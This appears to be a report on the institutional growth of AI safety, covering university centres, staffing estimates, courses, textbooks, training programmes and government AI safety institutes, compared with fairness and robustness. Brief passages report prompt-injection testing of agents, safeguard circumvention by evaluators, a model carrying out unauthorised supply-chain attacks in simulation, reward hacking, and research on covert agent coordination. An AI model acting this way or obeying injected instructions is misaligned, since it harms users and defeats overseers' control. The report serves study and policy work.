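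Russell already had about $2.1 million from other funders, most of it committed, and would not have announced a centre without substantially more. He thought it could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50 percent chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, about $2.4 million a year, which is roughly a third of what Russell thought the centre could eventually spend.

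The ten professors listed in *Our People* by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) all hold posts in ordinary university departments, half of them outside Berkeley, and would keep their jobs if CHAI closed. Some work mostly on other topics, such as Emma Pierson, who studies inequality and healthcare. Research fellows and a few research scientists hold posts that depend more directly on the centre, and these are usually temporary.

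CHAI has still trained people who went on to build the field elsewhere. Adam Gleave, a PhD student there from 2017 to 2023, founded FAR.AI, which runs the Alignment Workshops. Karthika Mohan left a four-year postdoctoral position to become an assistant professor at Oregon State University. Moves like hers help a subject spread through universities, because new professors can take on their own students.

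### Later centres in the United States

Stanford's Center for AI Safety, founded in 2018, has a broader focus. Its *Executive Overview* (2026) reports three co-directors, 16 faculty affiliates, eight postdoctoral and visiting scholars and more than 30 graduate students. Two of the co-directors work in aeronautics and astronautics, and the third, Clark Barrett, works on mathematical proofs about software. Many of the affiliates study aircraft, robots or self-driving cars. One of the centre's five research areas is language models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Clark Barrett*, Barrett describes existential risk as one aspect of AI safety that the centre cares about.

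Stanford's funding is more varied than CHAI's. Companies can join for $50,000, $150,000 or $300,000 a year, and the upper two tiers include help with recruiting. Members can ask for their money to support a particular research area or professor, but the programme director decides how to allocate it. The results are public. According to the overview, core members include the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the consultancy Accenture, and other sponsors include DARPA, NSF and Open Philanthropy. This mix makes Stanford less dependent on any one funder, but it also favours research on problems that companies have today.

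Northwestern University opened its Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence in 2022. Campus Technology's *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI* (2022) reports that Underwriters Laboratories, known for safety-testing electrical products, committed $7 million over three years and would help run the centre. Northwestern wanted to improve equity as well as safety, so the centre could also count towards fairness research.

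The largest sum went to the newest centre, the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. New York's governor announced a $30 million gift and $25 million of state capital for it in January 2026. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) calls it the first independent AI research centre at an American public university. CHAI had already been at Berkeley, also a public university, for more than nine years, so the claim must rely on an unusual meaning of "independent".

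Binghamton began a national search for leaders and affiliated faculty. When the governor launched the centre in November, it had two interim co-directors, from Cornell Tech and Columbia (SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026)). More than 80 researchers will use the state's shared supercomputers to test advanced AI systems. They will work from their home institutions (Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026)), so they are affiliates, and the centre's effect on permanent jobs will depend on whom Binghamton hires.

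### The closure at Oxford

Other university institutes studied AI safety before CHAI. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. AI was one of many subjects at both. FHI's researchers also wrote about pandemics, human enhancement and the search for extraterrestrial life. CHAI fits the milestone better because AI safety was its main purpose from the start.

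The history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) shows that passing the three-year test does not guarantee a centre's survival. Oxford first approved FHI for three years, and it lasted for 19. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, even though Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made it famous and AI safety was attracting more money and attention than ever.

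This account comes from FHI's side, and Sandberg (2024) warns in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his history of the institute is neither unbiased nor complete. He does accept some responsibility on the institute's behalf. According to The Decoder's summary, his report concludes that FHI may have needed to put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. CHAI started in a stronger position because Russell had once chaired his department.

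Closing the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did little to stop its researchers' work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at FHI, had already become independent and had about 40 staff by 2025. But much of the work now happens outside Oxford, in organisations that do not award degrees.

| Research centre | Began | Main known funding | Academic staff | Sustained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
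| FHI, Oxford | 2005 | Philanthropic grants | About 10 researchers | Yes, but closed in 2024 |
| CHAI, Berkeley | 2016 | About $17.5 million in two Open Philanthropy grants | Ten professors, half at other universities | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety, Stanford | 2018 | Company memberships, federal grants and philanthropy | Three co-directors and 16 affiliates | Yes |
| Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence, Northwestern | 2022 | $7 million from Underwriters Laboratories | A network of researchers | Unclear; first funding was for three years |
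| Center for AI Responsibility and Research, Binghamton | 2026 | $30 million gift and $25 million from the state | Two interim co-directors and over 80 affiliates | Too early to tell |

The rough equivalent in fairness is the AI Now Institute, which opened at New York University in 2017, almost three years after the first FAT/ML workshop. AI safety got its centre much sooner after its own first workshop, mainly because a funder had decided to build the field and knew which professor it wanted to support.

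### How many people work on AI safety

A count from September 2025 put AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. The same compiler estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. These are the most detailed staffing figures for the field, but they are rough.

The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He guessed how many people at each one worked on AI safety from its staff list, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The technical list has about 620 full-time equivalent staff at 68 active organisations, and staff numbers grew by an average of about 21 percent a year from 2010.

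The 2025 total includes organisations that the 2022 count missed, so comparing the two totals exaggerates growth. The technical organisations on the new list that already existed in 2022 had about 400 FTEs in 2025, compared with the original 2022 estimate of 300. Some of them were smaller in 2022, so 400 is probably too high for that year if the list is complete. But if the true 2022 figure was close to 400, technical staffing grew by perhaps half to three-quarters in three years rather than doubling.

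The estimates for earlier years, by contrast, are too high. The compiler assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. One reader who was working in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in total, while the compiler counted about 50. The estimated long-run growth rate is therefore probably too low.

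The count also leaves out many people at companies. It includes only 90 technical staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined, because the compiler looked for teams that worked on safety full time. An engineer who spends half the week testing a model for dangerous abilities could easily be missing. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 members.

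Safety researchers at universities are even harder to count. A researcher at CHAI estimated that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 on the list, and pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Conference papers support this, as most recent safety papers have no link to a known safety organisation or funder. The list also leaves out most Chinese research groups, though it includes Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, which it dates to 2022.

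The list also overcounts in places. It includes Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and counts 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a staff member thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. But the omissions are probably larger than these errors, and the totals are best read as the number of people at known AI safety organisations, which is smaller than the number working on AI safety.

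The list has gaps, but it helps show where university research happens. University groups have about 130 of the 620 technical FTEs. CHAI and the Stanford centre account for 30 of these, and a student team at Harvard for five. The other 95 or so are in a dozen groups that each depend on one professor.

A research group that depends on one professor can do excellent work, but it usually lasts only as long as the professor stays. Sam Bowman's Alignment Research Group at New York University opened in 2022 and closed in 2024, and Bowman now works at Anthropic. A department with a permanent post in AI safety would have had to look for a successor. When the post is in computer science generally, the department can replace an alignment researcher with someone who works on databases.

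### Courses and doctoral centres

Teaching began in graduate seminars. In autumn 2018 Russell and Andrew Critch, who had helped organise the 2016 ICML workshop, taught a Berkeley course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence. The course came a little over two years after the workshop, compared with just under two years for the early fairness course at Utah.

Stanford now has one of the longest lists of courses. Its Center for AI Safety names 13, including *Introduction to AI Safety* and a seminar on the subject. Most of the others are standard engineering courses that its faculty teach, such as *State Estimation and Filtering*, which covers working out a vehicle's position from noisy measurements. The list shows how the centre defines its subject but overstates how much Stanford teaches about AI safety in the narrower sense. One introductory course and a seminar are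 still much less than bioethics has, since most American medical schools made courses in it compulsory. Universities seldom publish enrolments for individual courses, so it is hard to say how many students take them.

Britain has gone further by paying for entire doctoral programmes. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, supports centres for doctoral training, which admit a group of PhD students each year and teach them together. In February 2019, as part of a £100 million investment, it chose King's College London to lead a centre on safe and trusted AI with Imperial College (King's College London, *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*, 2019). The centre planned to fund up to 15 students a year for five years, starting that September (ILLC, *Multiple PhD Position in Safe and Trusted AI*, 2019). Its second intake had 11 students (UKRI CDT in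 Safe and Trusted AI, 2020).

The British government was paying to train researchers in something called AI safety four years before NSF announced SLES, but the students were learning a rather different subject. The *PhD programme* at the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI centres on symbolic AI, in which a system reasons with explicit rules and facts. For example, if a valve in a chemical plant must stay shut while a pump is running, a researcher can try to prove that the system will never break that rule. A large language model has no such list of rules to check. Researchers can still use symbolic methods to check or restrict what a language model does, but the symbolic approach avoids much of the alignment problem by starting with systems that people can read.

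King's College London has since started its own doctoral programme in safe, trusted and responsible AI, which it describes as building on the UKRI centre's success. This is a fairly convincing case of a university continuing a subject after an initial award.

The University of York runs a newer doctoral centre, SAINTS. It was among 12 centres that shared £117 million from UKRI, and it grew out of a programme on the safety of autonomous systems that the Lloyd's Register Foundation supports. University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023) calls it Britain's first and only multidisciplinary PhD programme solely on AI safety. The claim to be first depends on the word "multidisciplinary", since the King's centre was already four years old. York's students come from subjects including computer science, law, philosophy, sociology and economics, and the PhD takes four years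 full time or eight part time, according to University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*.

The *UKRI AI CDT in Safe AI Systems (SAINTS)* at York invited applications for funded places starting in September 2026. Its first full-time students are not due to finish until about 2028, so the centre has barely begun to affect the supply of researchers.

### Two textbooks with different priorities

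AI safety's main textbook is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit unconnected with Stanford's centre of the same name. It came out in late 2024, about eight and a half years after the field's first workshop. The same gap in fairness was about nine years. The French Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, produces another textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. Both books are free to read online, so they are easy to adopt, but adoption is hard to measure because a teacher can assign one chapter without buying anything.

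Textbooks are a good test of what Whitley called cognitive institutionalization, or agreement on a field's concepts and problems. Physics students at different universities learn Newton's laws in their first term. If AI safety has reached anything like that level of agreement, the two books should start from roughly the same problems.

Hendrycks's textbook and the *Atlas* largely cover the same topics. Both discuss deliberate misuse of AI, systems that escape human control, and reward hacking, which Hendrycks calls proxy gaming and the *Atlas* calls specification gaming. Both also treat governance as part of the subject, which *Concrete Problems* did not.

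They differ more over what students need to know to deal with these problems. Hendrycks gives whole chapters to safety engineering, complex systems and collective action. His readers learn why a nuclear plant relies on several imperfect barriers instead of a single good one, and why companies that would all prefer to test their models for longer may still rush to release them. In his account, many of the worst risks come from competition and careless organisations as well as from the models themselves.

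The *Atlas* gives separate chapters to scalable oversight, interpretability and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though its training rewarded the right one. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway. It still played the game skilfully, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Designing the reward more carefully would not necessarily prevent this, because the reward was correct throughout training.

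The two books' priorities are compatible, but they suggest that researchers agree more about what could go wrong than about which methods everyone in the field should know. University programmes differ more than the books do. A student could learn to prove properties of explicit rules at King's, study the safety of autonomous machines at York, or work on inferring human values at Berkeley, and call any of these AI safety.

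Russell's general textbook may reach more students than either of these. More than 1,300 universities use it, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The fourth edition, from 2020, discusses safety in a chapter that also covers philosophy and ethics. That chapter could be the only introduction to AI safety that many computer scientists get.

### Training outside universities

AGI Safety Fundamentals, the most influential course in AI safety, did not begin as a university course. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote the curriculum, and the course started in 2021. Participants read set papers and blog posts, then met each week in small groups with someone who already knew the material. BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit, took over the course and has since taught thousands of people online.

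Student groups use a similar format. The Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia invited students to apply by 6 September 2026 for introductory fellowships in AI safety and AI policy. Students usually get no academic credit for these programmes, but a few students can start one without waiting for a department to design and approve a course.

MATS, which covers the next stage, began in 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Its mentoring lasts about three months, with longer extensions for some participants. GovAI runs comparable programmes for policy. It reports that in 2025 it accepted its largest group of year-long visitors, and people from its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

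In most sciences, a PhD supervisor suggests a problem that is worth solving and possible to solve, points out mistakes, and introduces the student to people who may offer a job. MATS and GovAI offer these parts of a doctorate in programmes that last months instead of years. Their mentors can also come from AI companies and non-profits, where many of the most experienced safety researchers work. Because AI safety has so few professors, universities alone could not have trained people nearly as quickly.

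Speed matters particularly here because a PhD student may start by studying one generation of models and finish several generations later. Trying out a research career for three months also costs the person and the funder less than trying it for five years. The results can be good, judging by how many conference papers MATS has led.

A three-month programme suits an experiment on an existing model much better than a new theory, which may turn out to be wrong only after two years. Short programmes may be one reason so much safety research now tests or attacks language models, although the main conferences and the companies also reward that work. A doctorate also gives students time to learn neighbouring subjects and to disagree with their supervisors. Someone who needs a job offer or another grant by the end of the summer has less freedom to do either.

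The field also loses future teachers. Universities normally expect a professor to have a PhD, so a researcher who goes straight from MATS to a company helps the field now but can't easily get a university post later. If most of the best people make that choice, the field will still have too few professors and so will keep depending on short programmes.

Some charities try to avoid this by paying for doctorates. The Future of Life Institute funds PhD students and postdoctoral researchers through its Vitalik Buterin fellowships, and keeps a list of professors to help applicants find a mentor. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports PhD students who study how AI systems interact with one another and with people. One of its new fellows will look for the circuits inside models that let AI agents coordinate secretly. The foundation chose 14 fellows for 2026 from 240 applications, 35 percent more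 than the year before (Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*).

That is about one place for every 17 applicants, so there is no shortage of people who want to do a PhD in the area. More fellowships would help, but each new student also needs a supervisor, and charities can create fellowships much faster than supervisors.

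## Government AI safety institutes

Governments have hired AI safety specialists faster than universities have created posts for them. Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff by mid-2026, compared with about 130 at all the university groups in the September 2025 staffing count. It opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, seven years and four months after the first safety workshop. The United States announced its own institute the same week. Both governments have since removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The renaming could mean that the field lost official recognition, or only that its work continued under another name.

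### What the institutes do

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading AI systems before their release and informs policymakers about emerging risks. It also conducts and funds research on reducing those risks. Institutes in other countries do some combination of the same work.

Inspect, the open-source testing software that the British institute released in 2024, divides a test into three parts. A dataset supplies the tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. A solver runs the model on each task with whatever instructions and tools the tester allows, and a scorer checks whether the model succeeded. Testers can change one part and keep the others. If a model fails a hacking task when it can only write text but succeeds when it can run programs, testing it without tools would make it look safer than it is. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance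 Approach Needs a Second Act* that evaluators in several countries, including the United States, now use Inspect.

The institutes also work on measurement itself, because a model may pass a test once and fail the same test a minute later. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent attempts, the standard error of that share is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

After 100 attempts, the standard error of a model's measured success rate is 5 percentage points if the model succeeds half the time, but only about 1 point if it succeeds 99 percent of the time. Running every test the same number of times wastes computing on results that are already clear. In 2026 the AI Security Institute released optstop, a tool that stops running a test once the estimate is precise or stable.

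Research grants are a smaller part of the institutes' work. Besides the Alignment Project, the British institute runs a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should avoid becoming a research funder because that would give its technical staff too much to do.

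The AI Security Institute's advice now reaches the top of government. In September 2026 its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Two months later the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that they thought AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain about this (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

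### Britain's institute

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. The government later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, then turned it into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

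The institute is well funded for a young research body. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses it, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that money covers the same four years, it raises the planned budget by half.

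According to DSIT's annual report (2026), the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. These agreements are voluntary, and the institute cannot order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault.

This weakness became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British testers got their access back after 17 days. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they were evaluating the latest models by 12 October, after work with the developers and the US government.

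In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's approach. The committee was also concerned that when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company currently decides. The government had by then proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

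### The American centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. NIST has no power to regulate AI companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute then tested models from both companies jointly with its British counterpart.

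The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump took office. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, converted the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presenting the change as a break with regulation. The new centre kept the voluntary agreements with developers and still tested for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. Its new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems and to oppose what the administration considered burdensome regulation abroad.

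In one of its first major evaluations, in September 2025, the centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Testers planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing an ordinary job. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models tested. The centre has the job of promoting American AI, so it had an interest in this result, but the method is standard safety testing, and the centre published enough detail for others to try something similar.

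The centre's position worsened in 2026. Its new director lasted only days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, which members of Congress had been asking about since August. The administration had also renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name does not mean the centre studies only systems far more capable than people.

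Control was moving towards the White House as well. On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would transfer there. They would answer to Trump's science and cybersecurity advisers, whom Lutnick had invited months earlier to help manage the centre. ABC News reports that critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but outsiders will find it hard to check for interference while the results stay secret. The White House had also not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

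NIST was still developing public tests. In July 2026 it launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data can help because a model that has seen the questions during training may score well without having the skill.

### Institutes elsewhere

Other governments followed within about 15 months of the Bletchley summit. The dates below are first occurrences, and none of these bodies can pass the three-year test before February 2027.

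| Body | Began | Main functions |
|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Writes guides to testing and red-teaming; coordinates work across ministries |
| EU AI Office | February 2024 | Enforces EU rules on general-purpose models; can demand information, test models and fine developers |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Researches testing and safe model design at Nanyang Technological University |
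| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Conducts and funds research, with C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Evaluates risks and advises on policy from inside a state research institute |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Coordinates universities and other partners, including on bias and deepfakes |

The institutes differ more than their names suggest. Singapore gave the title to an existing university research centre, while India chose a network instead of a single laboratory. India's institute also uses the broad definition of safety, since much of its early work would count as fairness or AI ethics in this report. Companies can be fined for refusing to cooperate with the EU AI Office, but not for refusing to cooperate with the British institute. However, the Office is a regulator inside the European Commission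 with many duties besides safety research, so its creation is a different kind of milestone from the founding of a scientific institute.

China separates technical expertise from official power. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in discussions with foreign institutes and draws on its members' researchers. It is a coalition rather than a government laboratory with its own large testing staff, and it has no power to compel companies. China's internet regulator has that power and requires many public chatbots to register before launch, but the registration tests focus more on what chatbots say, including about politics, than on whether people could lose control of them.

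### A network and a shared scientific report

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, several governments agreed that their institutes should work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

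The network's most practical work has been joint testing. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on a model from Meta. They found that small differences in test setup could change the model's score. Such differences could make it hard for governments to rely on each other's results, since one country might report that a model is dangerous while another clears it. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents.

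In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name describes their technical work quite well and avoids "safety", a word the American government had dropped. The members also commit to less under this name, because they can measure AI without agreeing on which results would make a system unsafe.

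The *International AI Safety Report* still has "safety" in its title. Governments at Bletchley commissioned it as a shared account of the evidence, and Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's founder, has chaired it from the start. An interim edition by 75 experts came out in May 2024, and a full edition by 96 experts followed in January 2025. Two shorter updates came out in late 2025, and a second full edition, with over 100 experts, in February 2026. Britain has sponsored the work and provides its secretariat through the AI Security Institute.

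About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. Bengio's method is faster and gives diplomats less chance to weaken an awkward finding, but it also lets a government take part without accepting the conclusions. The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one.

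The two full editions of the *International AI Safety Report* also differ in scope. The 2025 edition has a section on bias, which it treats as one way AI systems malfunction. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced AI abilities, which leaves little room for unfair lending or hiring software. The report has therefore moved closer to the narrow definition of AI safety, while some of the institutes were dropping "safety" from their names.

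### Fairness and robustness never got an institute

No major government seems to have created a comparable institute for fairness alone. Britain came closest with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it set up in 2018, about four years after the first FAT/ML workshop. In 2020 the centre published a large review of bias in decisions about hiring, lending, policing and local services. But the centre covered all of data ethics, mainly gave advice, and did not test the leading models. The government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024.

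In the United States, agencies with broader responsibilities have done the government's work on fairness. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, started an initiative on algorithmic fairness in 2021. NIST published guidance on bias in AI in 2022. In 2019, it had tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on millions of photographs, much as a safety institute tests models. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched two different people far more often when the people were Asian or African American than when they were white, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often.

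Robustness has a similar history. In September 2023, a few weeks before the safety institutes appeared, the National Security Agency announced an AI Security Center to help protect AI systems from theft and attack. The center is a dedicated unit, but it belongs to an intelligence agency and serves national security more than a research field. In January 2024, NIST published a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, which it later updated.

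Fairness and robustness probably had less need for new institutions than AI safety did. Discrimination was already illegal in many settings, and regulators were responsible for preventing it. Security agencies already dealt with attackers. No agency was responsible for assessing whether a company's next model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control, so governments that worried about this had to create one.

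Robustness researchers have nevertheless gained a good deal from the safety institutes. Much of the British institute's work consists of trying to break models' safeguards, which could count as either safety or robustness research. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also reported progress. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards against one kind of biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

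### Whether safety lost its standing

The renamings can be read as ending a short period in which governments recognised AI safety as a subject of its own, and some evidence from both countries supports this reading. The British announcement, reposted by the trade body ADS as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), put national security and crime first. In March 2025 NIST sent its outside partners a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness. AI safety is also a young field, and a researcher who wants a career in it may find it harder to persuade a university or funder that it has a future if governments avoid its name.

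Kyle, however, said that the British institute's work would not change, and the evidence since mostly supports him. At its founding in 2023, the institute described its mission as minimising surprise to Britain and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a 2025 notice issued under the institute's new name, uses almost the same wording. The Alignment Project, the institute's largest investment in alignment research, also came after the name change.

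The AI Security Institute's published work is still recognisably AI safety. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) covers autonomous behaviour and safeguards as well as hacking, biology and chemistry. In September 2026 its testers reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other programs rely on) without permission, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. This was a test of alignment because it checked whether the model would carry out such an attack when nobody wanted it to, whereas a traditional security test would check whether a criminal could use the model for one.

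Fairness lost more than safety did when the British institute was renamed. The 2023 plans for the institute included harms to society, but the government announced alongside the new name that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. By the narrow definition used here, its remit arguably moved closer to AI safety, even though the new name dropped the word "safety".

The American record is harder to reconcile with the idea that only the label changed. The institute's budget was always small, so it is not the best evidence of decline. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, and ABC News gives the same figure for 2026, about an eighth of the British budget. An institute that does not publish its tests can still inform the president, but it gives other researchers nothing to check or build on. Turnover among directors must also make it harder to plan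 research or keep skilled staff.

The American centre, CAISI, depended heavily on the administration of the day for its leadership and permission to publish, which is a more likely cause of its disruption than the 2025 renaming. It was still publishing evaluations that autumn, and the worst disruption came in 2026. The British institute has also depended on political support, but it kept that support under prime ministers from two parties and had several times as much money to build up a staff.

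The British and American institutes both reached their third anniversaries in November 2026 and were still funded, so both pass the three-year test if a renamed institute counts as the same one. The British case is convincing, but the American institute passes only because it is still funded. It has an acting director and has published no research recently.

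## Whether AI safety's pace resembles fairness or robustness

AI safety took longer than fairness to get public grants and its own conference, but less time than robustness, counting from each field's first workshop at a main machine-learning conference. This ranking is tentative because robustness has two possible starting dates ten years apart, and the three fields gained these forms of support in different orders.

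### Three timetables on one clock

Each column below starts from the field's main starting date. No government has created an institute for fairness or robustness alone, so the last row gives the nearest equivalents.

| Milestone | Fairness, from December 2014 | Robustness, from December 2007 | AI safety, from June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public grant programme | 4 years 3 months (March 2019) | 11 years 2 months (February 2019) | 6 years 8 months (February 2023) |
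| Dedicated conference | 3 years 2 months (February 2018) | 15 years 2 months (February 2023) | 8 years 7 months (February 2025) |
| Textbook | About 9 years (2023) | About 11 years (2019) | About 8½ years (late 2024) |
| Government body | About 4 years (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2018) | 15 years 9 months (AI Security Center, September 2023) | 7 years 4 months (AI Safety Institute, November 2023) |

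The wait for public grants was 51 months for fairness, 80 for safety and 134 for robustness. Safety's wait was 29 months longer than fairness's and 54 months shorter than robustness's, so safety is closer to fairness on this measure.

The wait for a conference gives a less clear result. It was 38 months for fairness, 103 for safety and 182 for robustness. Safety was 65 months slower than fairness and 79 months faster than robustness, which again puts it closer to fairness. But safety took 2.7 times as long as fairness, while robustness took only 1.8 times as long as safety, so safety is closer to robustness by ratio. Ratios are probably the better guide, since a year's delay matters more to a three-year-old field than to a fifteen-year-old one. Even so, the resemblance is weak because it depends on whether the waits are compared by ratio or by difference.

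Textbook publication dates barely separate safety from fairness. The dates are also imprecise, because draft chapters of the fairness textbook appeared online several years before MIT Press published it. The robustness book is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Joseph and colleagues, which *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) lists among its resources.

### Other starting dates

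The start of AI safety could be dated earlier than the 2016 workshop, to a conference on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute and another Oxford programme held it on 10 and 11 December 2012. According to Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), one question at the conference was how to predict the effects of superintelligent machines. *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, an editorial introducing papers from the conference, names Bostrom as an academic organiser and credits Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later co-edited the first SafeAI volume, with much of the practical work. The conference happened to open on the same day as the Brussels workshop that gives fairness its earlier start.

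SafeAI itself, in January 2019, is the latest reasonable start for safety. The table shows the wait in months from every candidate.

| Starting point | Months to public grants | Months to dedicated conference |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness: Brussels workshop, December 2012 | 75 | 62 |
| Fairness: FAT/ML, December 2014 | 51 | 38 |
| Robustness: NeurIPS workshop, December 2007 | 134 | 182 |
| Robustness: NeurIPS workshop, December 2017 | 14 | 62 |
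| Safety: Oxford conference, December 2012 | 122 | 146 |
| Safety: ICML workshop, June 2016 | 80 | 103 |
| Safety: SafeAI, January 2019 | 49 | 72 |

Safety took at least ten months longer than fairness to get its own conference under all six combinations of their starting dates. ILIAD, a conference of a little over 100 people on the mathematical side of alignment, first met in the summer of 2024, about half a year before IASEAI. If ILIAD counts as safety's first conference instead of IASEAI, the smallest gap is still a few months.

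The result for grants is less stable. Safety was slower than fairness in four of the six combinations, but slightly faster with a 2019 start.

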